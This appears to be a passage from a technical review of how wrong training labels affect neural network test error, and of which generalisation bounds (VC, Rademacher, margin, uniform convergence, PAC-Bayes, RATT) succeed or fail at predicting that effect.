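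*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) gives a partial answer. It proves that overfitting is tempered rather than catastrophic for two kinds of deep network whose weights can take only two values. One is the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels, and the other is drawn at random from all the networks that fit them. Gradient descent, however, neither searches for the smallest network nor draws one at random. The result also depends on the statistical properties of the noise. For arbitrary noise, the theorem gives an upper limit on test error, and the curve of error against the share of wrong labels can stay below that limit without being a straight line. The theorem therefore explains the limit on the harm better than it explains the slope.

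### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Test error can be much lower than the share of wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on a dataset with 89% wrong labels and got a test error of about 9%.

"Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" kept MNIST's correct labels and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. With 100 added, each of the ten classes gets 10 random labels on average. The true class also has the one correct label, so it averages 11 of the 101 labels, against 10 for every other class. About 89% of the labels are then wrong, but the true class is still the most common on average.

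That margin is too small to identify the true class of a single image reliably. Chance typically moves each count by about 3, so one of the nine wrong classes will often come out ahead. Over 1,000 images of the same digit, the expected totals are 11,000 votes for the true class and 10,000 for every other class, while chance moves each total by only about 95. A network that treats the 1,000 images alike is therefore very likely to learn the right answer, while one that memorises labels image by image can't do so reliably.

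This count also gives a rough estimate of how much data a network needs. Doubling the number of random labels per correct one leaves the lead of the true class unchanged but multiplies the chance variation by √2. Doubling the number of images as well restores the ratio of lead to variation, so the number of correctly labelled images needed should grow in proportion to the number of random labels per correct one. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels at 10 random labels each and about 10,000 at 50 each. The whole training set grew much faster, from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

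Results were similar on harder datasets, though with a smaller share of random labels. A 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 random labels per correct one. On ImageNet with 5 random labels per correct one, an 18-layer ResNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of images. Accuracy also depended on architecture. On MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one, a perceptron without hidden layers reached only about 40%.

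These networks almost certainly did not interpolate, though Rolnick and colleagues do not report training accuracy. In the main experiments, they put the random labels on repeated copies of the same images, so one image could appear 101 times with conflicting labels. A network gives the same answer to identical images, so it could match at best about 15 of those 101 labels. In a control experiment, they put the random labels on images that had not been used for the correct ones. This made interpolation possible in principle, and test accuracy was essentially the same. Memorising the random labels should have made test accuracy collapse, so that network probably did not memorise them.

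They attribute this to averaging during training. Each step of gradient descent uses a batch of examples. In a large batch, random labels pull the network towards different classes and roughly cancel out, leaving a weak pull towards the true classes. With an infinite batch, the random labels would only add a penalty that is smallest when the network gives every class the same score. This penalty makes the network less confident but does not change which class it ranks first. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made training more robust, and in their simulation of an infinite batch, accuracy did not fall at all as noise increased.

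Dilution also leaves the number of correct labels unchanged, whereas the replacement experiments reduce it. Rolnick and colleagues show that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. That loss cannot fully explain the slope of one, however, because the harm in the replacement experiments remained even as larger training sets supplied more correct labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's results suggest that memorisation is the deciding factor. With 80% wrong labels, their networks' test error was as low as 14% early in training, then rose to 80%.

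### How the kind of noise changes the curve

For a method that averages, the curve depends on whether the true class stays ahead. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this for classifiers that learn the probability of each noisy label correctly as data grow, a property known as consistency. Suppose that a share p of labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If a class has true probability t at some point, its noisy label there has probability

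**p/(K − 1) + (1 − pK/(K − 1)) × t.**

As long as p is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of t is positive, so the most probable true class is also the most probable noisy label. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. At p = 0.8, an image that certainly belongs to one class has that label with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.089. A consistent classifier therefore converges to the lowest possible error without correcting for the noise.

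For pair-flip noise the limit is only 50%, because all the wrong labels for a class name the same other class. The theorem does not cover networks whose test error settles on a line of slope one as the noise rate rises, since these are not consistent. Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both kinds of noise. With evenly spread noise, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate was close to 90%, and with pair-flip noise the networks tolerated rates up to about 50%. The flat curves suggest that these networks were averaging over their labels much more than the interpolating Wide ResNets were.

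Rolnick and colleagues varied the noise between these two forms. On MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made one wrong class more and more common until it was as common as the true class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two classes were almost equally common. On CIFAR-10, adding randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did about half as much harm as adding randomly labelled images from CIFAR-10, and adding randomly labelled images of pure static did none. Wrong labels seem to reduce accuracy mainly on images that resemble the mislabelled ones.

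If a network memorises its labels, its test error should depend on the share that are wrong and hardly at all on which wrong classes they name. Baygorrea and Gomes's results roughly support this. Under pair-flip noise at rates of 10 to 40%, final accuracy on MNIST was on average 18 points below the best accuracy during training, or 0.73 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Under evenly spread noise at 20 and 40%, the corresponding figure was 0.71. The 50% limit for pair-flip noise therefore applies to networks that average over their labels, and a network that memorises them loses much of its accuracy well before 50%.

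Human errors are harder to place on the curve, because they partly resemble pair-flip noise but also depend on the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues found that noise biased towards easily confused classes did slightly less harm than noise biased towards random ones, and suggest that this helps to explain good results on real noisy datasets. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, also conclude that uniform noise is more harmful than typical real-world noise. They measure adversarial error, which counts an input as wrong if a small, deliberately chosen change makes the model misclassify it. They prove that uniform noise raises this error almost as much as the worst possible placement of the same number of wrong labels, because it scatters them everywhere and many inputs therefore have one nearby. The ranking may differ for ordinary test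 error, which counts only mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### When every label is wrong

Once more than 90% of the labels are wrong, the true class is the least common label, so averaging over the labels leads the network away from it. When every MNIST training label was wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's network ended with a test accuracy of 0.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the accuracy was 1.6%.

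A network could not avoid the right answer so reliably unless it had learned to recognise the true class. If an image is equally likely to belong to any of ten classes, the uncertainty about its class is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A label that is certain to be wrong rules out one class and leaves log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so it carries about 0.15 bits of information. The network's predictions on test images carried about 0.13 bits, most of what a wrong label could carry.

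When Baygorrea and Gomes made the labels truly random, either by drawing each one uniformly from all ten classes or by shuffling them among the images, test accuracy was 10.1% and the predictions carried less than 0.01 bits of information about the true class. These labels were also harder to fit. After 200 passes, the network had fitted 86 to 88% of the wrong ones, compared with 96% when every label was wrong. An experimenter who tries to get random labels by replacing every label with one from a wrong class therefore still gives the network something to learn.

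## Which generalisation bounds fail to predict the effect of wrong labels?

When a network fits wrong labels, its test error rises with their share, often almost point for point. Researchers found this by experiment. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, tries to limit the error on new data without measuring it. Its main tool is the generalisation bound, a theorem that gives, with high probability, an upper limit on a model's error on new data. Most bounds have the form

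**error on new data ≤ training error + complexity term.**

The complexity term usually grows with the variety of rules the model could have learned, and shrinks as the training set grows. Training and test error are both measured on labels from the same process, so the complexity term limits the generalisation gap. An interpolating network has zero training error, so the bound on its test error equals the complexity term. If a bound is 100% or more, it is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

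### Three measures that leave out the labels

Zhang and colleagues aimed their random-label experiments at three standard ways of measuring complexity.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "class one if the input is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never put the lower of two points in class one and the higher in class two. For n training examples, the limit on the gap is proportional to √(VC dimension / n), leaving aside a small allowance for unlucky training sets. The two-layer network with 2n + d parameters described earlier can give any n points any labels. Its VC dimension is therefore at least n, so the square root is at least 1 and the limit does not shrink as n grows.

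Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of rules can match coin flips on the actual training inputs. For two classes, coded as +1 and −1, it is

**R = E[ max over h of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ].**

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, h is a rule from the class, each σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over these random signs. A rule that matches a share q of the signs scores 2q − 1. R is 0 if the class contains a single rule, which matches half the signs on average, and 1 if the class contains a perfect match for every pattern of signs. The corresponding bound limits the gap to about R plus a term that shrinks with n. Since the formula describes almost exactly what happens in a random-label experiment, Zhang and colleagues expect R to be close to 1 for the networks they trained.

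A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example, in any training set, hardly changes the loss on any input. Such an algorithm has a small generalisation gap. An algorithm that memorises random labels is not uniformly stable. The trained network gives a training image its assigned label, but if that image had been left out, the network would have predicted that label about one time in ten. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent is stable when it takes few enough steps, but for networks their guarantee covers only a few passes through the data.

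The argument against all three measures has five steps:

1. None of the measures depends on the training labels. The VC dimension depends on the class of rules, Rademacher complexity on the class and the images, and uniform stability on the algorithm.
2. Each measure therefore gives the same limit on the gap for CIFAR-10 with true labels as for CIFAR-10 with random labels.
3. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of 90.2%, a gap of about 90 percentage points.
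4. A limit that holds for random labels must therefore be at least about 90 points.
5. The same limit applies to true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points.

Such a bound can therefore guarantee only that the network trained on true labels has an error of at most about 90%, which is what guessing would give. Sharper mathematics cannot lower this figure, because the measures do not take the labels into account. For the same reason, the bound does not change as the corruption rate rises, even though the network's test error increases.

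A bound may fail for a small share of training sets, so a single run could be an exception. But all five networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy. The theorems are still true, but they are uninformative here. A complexity measure that depends on the labels, or on the weights that training produces, could still give a more informative bound.

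### What a better bound has to predict

A useful bound must therefore predict a higher error when more of the labels are corrupted. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis include this in the first of seven requirements for a theory that predicts error:

- **Data complexity:** the prediction rises and falls with the true error when the dataset changes.
- **Training set size:** it follows the true error as examples are added.
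- **Architecture:** it reflects differences between kinds of network.
- **Optimisation algorithm:** it reflects differences between training methods and settings.
- **Non-vacuous:** it is below 100%, and preferably close to the true error.
- **Efficiently computable:** researchers can calculate it in practice.
- **Rigorous:** a theorem guarantees it under stated assumptions.

Corrupting labels tests the first requirement more cleanly than comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10, because it makes the task harder without changing the images, the network or the number of examples. The test is also lenient, since a bound passes if it changes in the same direction as the test error, even if it is a thousand times too large.

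### Weight norms and margins

The size of a network's weights can depend on the labels it was trained on. Kernel regression, which predicts labels from a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, shows why. Suppose two training images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 1 to themselves. To give both the label 1, the method puts a coefficient of 0.526 on each, since 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1. To give them the labels 1 and −1, it needs coefficients of 10 and −10, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The squared norm of the weights is the sum of each label times its coefficient, which is 1.05 in the first case and 20 in the second. Random labels often assign similar images to different classes, so fitting them takes larger weights.

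Sanjeev Arora and colleagues turned this quantity into a bound for very wide two-layer networks in 2019. Its main term is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where y lists the training labels and H is a table of similarities derived from the network. The bound rose as more labels were corrupted on both MNIST and CIFAR.

For ordinary deep networks, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined two quantities. The margin of a training example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and so measures how decisively the network fits that example. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Bartlett and colleagues multiply this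 product by a correction that depends on how the weights are distributed, and call the result the spectral complexity. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

**test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + (input length × spectral complexity) / (γ × √n).**

It holds for every positive γ at once. A large γ shrinks the second term but leaves more training examples below the margin.

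Margins and spectral norms are useful in a bound only when combined. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Scaling up the weights could therefore push a bound that depended only on margins towards zero for any interpolating network, including one trained on random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason a valid bound has to normalise the margin. The last layer's spectral norm also grows tenfold, so the ratio of margin to spectral norm stays the same.

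Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using either true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar for both, but when divided by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels, which gives a higher bound. During training, the product of spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed that growth. The ordinary norm of the weights did not follow the gap in this way.

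These bounds pass the test that the three older measures fail. But Bartlett and colleagues compared only true labels with random ones, so their results do not show whether the bound tracks test error when only some labels are random. By their measure, CIFAR-100 with true labels was also about as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random ones. They consider this consistent with their untuned network's large test error on CIFAR-100, but it suggests that the measure is coarse. The bounds are also vacuous, as were all the margin bounds for deep networks that Valle-Pérez and Louis knew of in 2020.

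### More data, larger bounds

A vacuous bound might still be informative if it rose and fell with the true error, but two bounds tested in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) rose as test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on up to 32,768 MNIST images, one image at a time, until the networks fitted 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images, n, increased, test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Between 128 and 32,768 images, test error therefore fell elevenfold and the bounds rose at least 43-fold. The plotted bounds ranged from roughly 10,000 to a few hundred thousand, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

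These bounds grow with the training set size n because they depend on the weights. The product of spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n, and the distance between the trained weights and their starting values rose at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds divide by √n, but that was not enough to offset the increase. Older bounds based on the number of parameters shrink as data are added, so the newer bounds are worse in this respect. Earlier work on kernel methods had also found norms that grew with the training set and attributed this to label noise, but here the labels were clean.

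This makes the bound's success on random labels less convincing. If weights can grow either because the labels are worse or because there are more labelled examples, we can't tell from a rise in the bound which has happened, and only worse labels should raise the predicted error.

The result depends on how the networks are trained. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better when each training step used more images. In a large comparison in 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues found other measures based on norms and margins that did follow the error as training sets grew, though nobody had derived bounds from them. The table shows where the main families of bounds stood in 2020, according to Valle-Pérez and Louis.

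| Basis of the bound | Rises with label corruption? | Follows the error as data are added? | Below 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | No | No, falls at the same rate for every dataset | No |
| Rademacher complexity of all the network's rules | No | No, usually falls as 1/√n | No |
| Norms and margins | Yes | Several rise instead | No |
| Kernels for very wide networks | Yes | Not tested | Yes, but close to 100% once corruption exceeds 20% |
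| Stability, measured on the actual data | Yes | Tested only for a single pass through the data | Shown only for a single pass |

### A classifier that fails when the noise is reversed

Nearly all of these bounds are proved using uniform convergence, the property that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. Researchers tighten such bounds by shrinking the class, for example to networks with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank it as far as possible, to the functions that the training algorithm produces from typical training sets. They proved that the bound can still be nearly vacuous, even when every function in that class has a test error close to zero.

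Their example is a linear classifier, shown here with round numbers. There are 100 training examples with labels of +1 or −1. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0707 times the label, and 10,000 noise coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/10,000. The noise part of an input has a length of about 1, while the dot product of the noise parts of two different inputs is only about ±0.01.

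Training takes one step of gradient descent from zero, which makes the weights equal to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier's score for an input, multiplied by the correct label so that a positive result means a correct answer, has up to three parts:

- **Signal.** All 100 examples agree on it, so it contributes 100 × 0.0707² = 0.5.
- **The input's own noise.** The weights contain the noise of every training example, so a training example's own noise contributes about 1.
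- **The noise of the other training examples.** About 100 terms of ±0.01 with random signs add up to roughly ±0.1.

| Input | Signal | Own noise | Other noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | 1 | ±0.1 | about 1.5, correct |
| New example | 0.5 | – | ±0.1 | about 0.5, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | ±0.1 | about −0.5, wrong |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the chance contribution is five times its typical size, which happens about three times in ten million. But reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels the same, makes the classifier get essentially all 100 examples wrong.

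The bell curve is symmetric, so before any data are drawn, the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Suppose it excludes a quarter. The reversals of those datasets make up at most another quarter, so for at least half of all datasets, the bound must hold on both the dataset and its reversal. For almost any of these, the classifier trained on the dataset has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversal. The bound must be at least as large as that difference, which is close to 100 percentage points. Choosing a different norm can't tighten the bound, because every classifier in the class already has a low test error.

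The original example has no wrong labels, but the same arithmetic applies when 20 of the 100 training labels are flipped. The signal's contribution falls to 0.3, because 20 examples now count against the other 80, but each flipped example's own noise still contributes 1 towards its wrong label. The classifier therefore fits all the wrong labels, yet its test error against the correct labels is only about 0.1%. Against noisy labels, its test error is about 20%, and so is its generalisation gap. Its error on the reversed dataset is still 100%, which is 80 points higher, so the bound must allow a gap of at least 80 points. As the number of flipped labels rises from 0 to 20 to 40, the true gap rises from 0 to about 20 to about 43 points, while the smallest gap the bound must allow falls from 100 to 80 to 57.

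Nagarajan and Kolter also tested the idea on a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it on between 4,096 and 65,536 points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. Test error fell steadily as they added data. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified every one of these moved points. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point. From this they conjecture that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training data. The weighted neighbour vote at the start of this report has the same structure, in which each wrong label causes errors only in a small region around it.

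The proof covers only particular data distributions, and bounds of the same type could be tight for others. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also relies on bounds being two-sided, which means they limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. On the reversed dataset, error is high on the sample and low on new data, which is the harmless direction. The argument would not apply to a bound that limited only how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques are two-sided in effect, and they extend the result to the usual form of PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a network chosen at random from many.

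### Can uniform convergence be repaired?

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails when applied directly to an interpolating model, and prove a similar failure for linear regression. They propose applying it to a substitute, or surrogate, that resembles the trained model but is easier to analyse. The generalisation gap of the trained model is then the sum of three parts:

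- the error of the trained model on new data minus that of the surrogate,
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate,
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained model.

Uniform convergence has to bound only the surrogate's gap. In the example with reversed noise, the surrogate could keep the signal weight and drop the 10,000 noise weights, which would leave a single parameter and therefore give a tight bound. A separate calculation would show that dropping the noise weights hardly changes the test error, because they contribute only about ±0.1 on a new example. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered such a stripped-down classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises. The objection is fair, and Negrea and colleagues describe their method as dividing the explanation into two parts, only one of which uniform convergence supplies.

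For regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is the model that the same method would have fitted to noiseless labels. When the model has enough freedom to interpolate, the trained model has zero training error, and the surrogate's error on each noisy label equals the noise in that label. The third part of the sum is therefore the average squared noise, so the calculation directly includes the amount of label noise. Computing the surrogate requires knowing the noise, so it is useful in proofs but not in practice. After another researcher found an error, the team had to adopt the conditions of an earlier theorem on linear regression, so the method recovers that theorem's result but no longer extends it.

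A more direct repair is to require the bound to hold only for functions that fit the training set perfectly, as *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does. The classifier in the example above does not fit the reversed dataset, so such a bound would not have to cover that pair.

They prove such a bound for linear regression with inputs drawn from a bell curve. Let T be the average squared length of an input, w* the true weights and σ² the variance of the label noise. The argument then has three steps:

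1. Every interpolating model whose weights have norm at most B has an expected squared error of at most about B²T/n.
2. If the inputs vary in enough different directions, some interpolating model has a norm of only about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). The first part pays for the signal and the second for memorising the noise.
3. Substituting this for B gives a limit of (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))².

If T grows more slowly than n, the second term in the brackets disappears as data are added and the bound tends to σ², the lowest error any method can have when measured against noisy labels. The bound therefore rises with the noise by the right amount, but only because the leading constant in step 1 is 1. Earlier results of this kind had larger constants, and a constant of 2 would have doubled the predicted error however much data there was.

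This is the clearest case of uniform convergence correctly predicting the effect of label noise, and it is evidence against the claim that the method is useless for interpolating models. But the setting is narrow. Koehler and colleagues leave inputs that do not follow a bell curve as an open problem, and they mainly apply their result to benign overfitting. The image classifiers in the previous section showed tempered overfitting, so a bound for them would have to reproduce a line of slope one.

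### Adding random labels on purpose

Random labels can also help to produce a bound. In *RATT* ("randomly assign, train and track"), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) give random labels to some unlabelled examples, add them to the training set and train as usual. A network that fits the original labels well and the random ones badly has probably learned a pattern that also holds for new data.

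With two classes, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. About half of the random labels are right by luck and half are wrong. The network's error on the lucky half should match its error on the original training data, so its error on the wrong half is about 2 × (error on the random labels) − (error on the original data).
2. The network trained on these particular wrong labels, so it should agree with them at least as often as it would agree with new wrong labels.
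3. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means being right. The network's accuracy on new data is therefore at least its error on the wrong half.

This gives

**test error ≤ error on original data + 1 − 2 × (error on random labels) + sampling term.**

If a network gets 2% of 50,000 original examples and 48% of 10,000 randomly labelled examples wrong, the first three terms come to 6% (2% + 100% − 2 × 48%), and the sampling term adds about 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. The formula does not include the network's complexity. Garg and colleagues prove that the term measuring the fit to random labels never exceeds the Rademacher complexity by more than a small sampling allowance. That term measures how well the trained network fit the random labels, whereas Rademacher complexity measures how well any network of the same kind could fit them.

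In a ten-class version on CIFAR-10, with randomly labelled data equal to 20% of the clean set, the main terms predicted an accuracy of at least 76.4% for a ResNet whose actual accuracy was 88.9%. On MNIST, the predicted minimum was 96.8% and the actual accuracy was 98.8%. At these sample sizes the sampling term subtracts another 30.7 points, so the full guarantee for CIFAR-10 is about 46%. This is still far higher than any bound in the table above could guarantee for such a network.

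Garg and colleagues prove step 2 only for models that minimise the number of training errors exactly and, under a mild stability condition, for linear models trained by gradient descent. They have to assume it for deep networks, though none of their experiments violated the resulting bound. A more important weakness for wrong labels is that the formula gives 0 + 1 − 0, or 100%, if the network fits all the random labels. The bounds are therefore useful only if early stopping or weight decay keeps the network from memorising the random labels, and they cannot explain why the interpolating networks of Zhang and colleagues did well on true labels. The method also bounds a network's error only after training, so it does not predict how much harm a given share of wrong labels will do.

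### Did these results end the search for bounds?

Martin and Mahoney (2017) had already argued for giving up worst-case limits. In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, they responded to the random-label experiments with methods from statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from its particles. Physicists had used these methods in the 1980s and 1990s to calculate the typical error of simple networks. Martin and Mahoney describe a network by two numbers. The load is the effective amount of data relative to the complexity of the model, and corrupting labels lowers it. The temperature measures the randomness in training, and stopping early raises it. On a plot of load against temperature, generalisation changes smoothly within some regions and abruptly at the borders between them. Corrupting labels can move a network across a border, and changing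 the length of training may bring it back.

This account explains several facts, including why early stopping can offset label noise. But it is purely qualitative, so it gives no value for the load at a corruption rate of 20%, and no test error to compare with a measurement. Its most distinctive feature is that test error can change abruptly, but in the measured curves test error rises steadily. The account also allows smooth change, so the curves do not refute it, but this flexibility makes it hard to test.

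In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging from solvable models, infinitely wide networks and simple empirical laws. In this research programme, they value accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case limits. They still accept statistical theory's current main answer, that deep learning favours simple functions that generalise well. But they think the theory does not explain how training produces that preference, and they list as an open question whether networks minimise any precise measure of complexity.

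LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reviewed that paper sceptically, then partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC now credits work on infinitely wide networks, especially Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, with a cumulative tradition and a successful practical rule for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a larger one. But LawrenceC still considers the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older approaches to generalisation bounds, based on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes, and adds that the work on wide networks addresses different questions.

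Bounds that ignore the labels fail to predict the effect of wrong labels, as do two-sided bounds in settings like the one with reversed noise. Other bounds do not necessarily fail. Koehler and colleagues used uniform convergence to obtain the correct effect of noise in one setting. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that Nagarajan and Kolter's proof does not apply to one-sided bounds that assume zero training error from the start, and they derive a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind. Simon and colleagues give reasons to expect a theory, but do not claim to have one that predicts how test error rises with wrong labels.

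In the comments on LawrenceC's post, one reader argued that the central puzzle was already solved, because simple functions correspond to a larger volume of parameter settings and so gradient descent finds them first. Others objected that this claim relies on singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning, where all parameter settings are weighted by how well they fit the data. They added that nobody has shown that gradient descent behaves the same way.

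## Can a preference for simple functions explain the effect of wrong labels?

The commenter who thought the puzzle was solved relied on an idea much older than deep learning. A huge number of rules fit any training set, but few of them are simple, so a simple rule that fits thousands of examples is unlikely to fit them by luck. Random mistakes have no short description, so a rule that fits them has to be more complicated, and we have less reason to trust it. To explain the experiments, this account has to predict how much test error rises, not only that it rises.

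### What a longer description costs

The countable-hypothesis bound turns the idea into a theorem. In the version given by Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, every possible rule h gets a probability P(h) before anyone sees the data, and these probabilities add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

**error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],**

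where n is the number of training examples. One way to favour simple rules is to set P(h) = 2^−L for a rule that takes L bits to write down, which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69 × L.

For a single rule chosen in advance, a training error far below the true error is unlikely, and becomes less likely as n grows. The bound has to hold for all rules at once, so it divides the permitted failure probability δ among them in proportion to P(h). A rule with a small share gets a wider margin. Neither the number of available rules nor the number of parameters appears in the formula. The bound still holds if P(h) is badly chosen, but it is larger.

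Suppose there are 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a rule of 10,000 bits gives every image its true class. If 18% of the training labels are wrong, an interpolating rule also has to encode 9,000 exceptions. It takes about 34,000 bits to specify which images they are and another 28,500 to specify which of the nine wrong classes each is labelled with. If all the labels are random, the 10,000-bit rule is useless and each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to encode. The table leaves out the small confidence term ln(1/δ).

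| Training labels | Bits needed | Bound | Sharper bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 18% wrong | 72,500 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random | 166,000 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

The last column is based on the probability, (1 − ε)ⁿ, that a rule with error ε fits n labels by luck. For an interpolating rule, this gives an error of at most 1 − 2^(−L/n). With random labels this bound is 90%, which equals the error of guessing.

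Both versions limit noisy test error, and both rise with the share of wrong labels. By the conversion for uniform replacement, a noisy test error of 0.71 corresponds to a test error of 0.66. Networks do much better. A network whose test error equalled the share of wrong labels would have a test error of 0.18 and a noisy test error of 0.32.

The 10,000-bit rule is also optimistic. The small Inception network's 1.65 million parameters take up about 53 million bits at ordinary precision, which would put the bound at 19. The bound is informative only if the trained network can be compressed to a tiny fraction of its size. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues did this in 2022 for a network with millions of parameters and guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That network was trained on correct labels, and one that has also stored 9,000 random exceptions can't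 be compressed nearly as well.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the theorem from one rule to a probability distribution Q over rules. In their usual form, they limit the average error of a rule drawn from Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q is from P, the probabilities fixed in advance. Spreading Q over many rules makes the divergence smaller. If 1,024 different rules of 10,000 bits each fit the training set and Q chooses among them at random, the divergence is 9,990 bits rather than 10,000, because the 10 bits that would specify one of the 1,024 rules are not needed.

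### The chance that a random network fits the labels

Taken to its limit, this saving leads to the bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis derive in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. They let Q cover every function that fits the training set S, weighted by its probability under P. The cost is then ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the total probability of all those functions. For a neural network, P(S) is the probability that randomly drawn weights give every training label correctly. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. For two classes the bound is

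**−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1).**

Here ε is the error of a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, δ allows for an unlucky training set, and γ allows for an unlucky draw of the network.

With 10,000 examples, a network with no preference among labellings would match the labels with probability 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010, and the bound would be about 50%, the error rate of guessing. A bound of 10% requires a probability of about 10^−458, which is 10^2,552 times larger. No architecture can raise the probability this much for random labels, because the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible labellings add up to one. The more random the labels are, the closer the bound must be to 50%.

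Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 10,000 training examples from each, corrupted a growing share of the labels, and trained a four-layer convolutional network and a two-layer perceptron until both fitted every label. The bound rose with the measured error on all three datasets and ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. It was also fairly close to the measured error, unlike the earlier kernel bounds for very wide networks.

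These results depend on approximations. Nobody can measure a probability of 10^−458 by sampling networks, so the calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. Computing P(S) then requires a second approximation, and neither approximation has a guaranteed accuracy. The resulting estimate cannot reflect the width of the network or the choice of optimiser, and the computing time grows with the cube of n. The theorem also applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, whereas the networks in the experiments were trained by gradient descent.

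They also prove that when error falls towards zero as a power of n, the bound differs from the error only by a constant factor. The proof does not cover training on wrong labels, because noisy test error then levels off above zero.

### Was any rethinking needed?

Wilson concludes from bounds like these that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity failed because they penalise a model for everything it could fit, whereas PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, which are decades old, penalise only the complexity of the solution it reached. A very flexible model can therefore still generalise if it has what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others.

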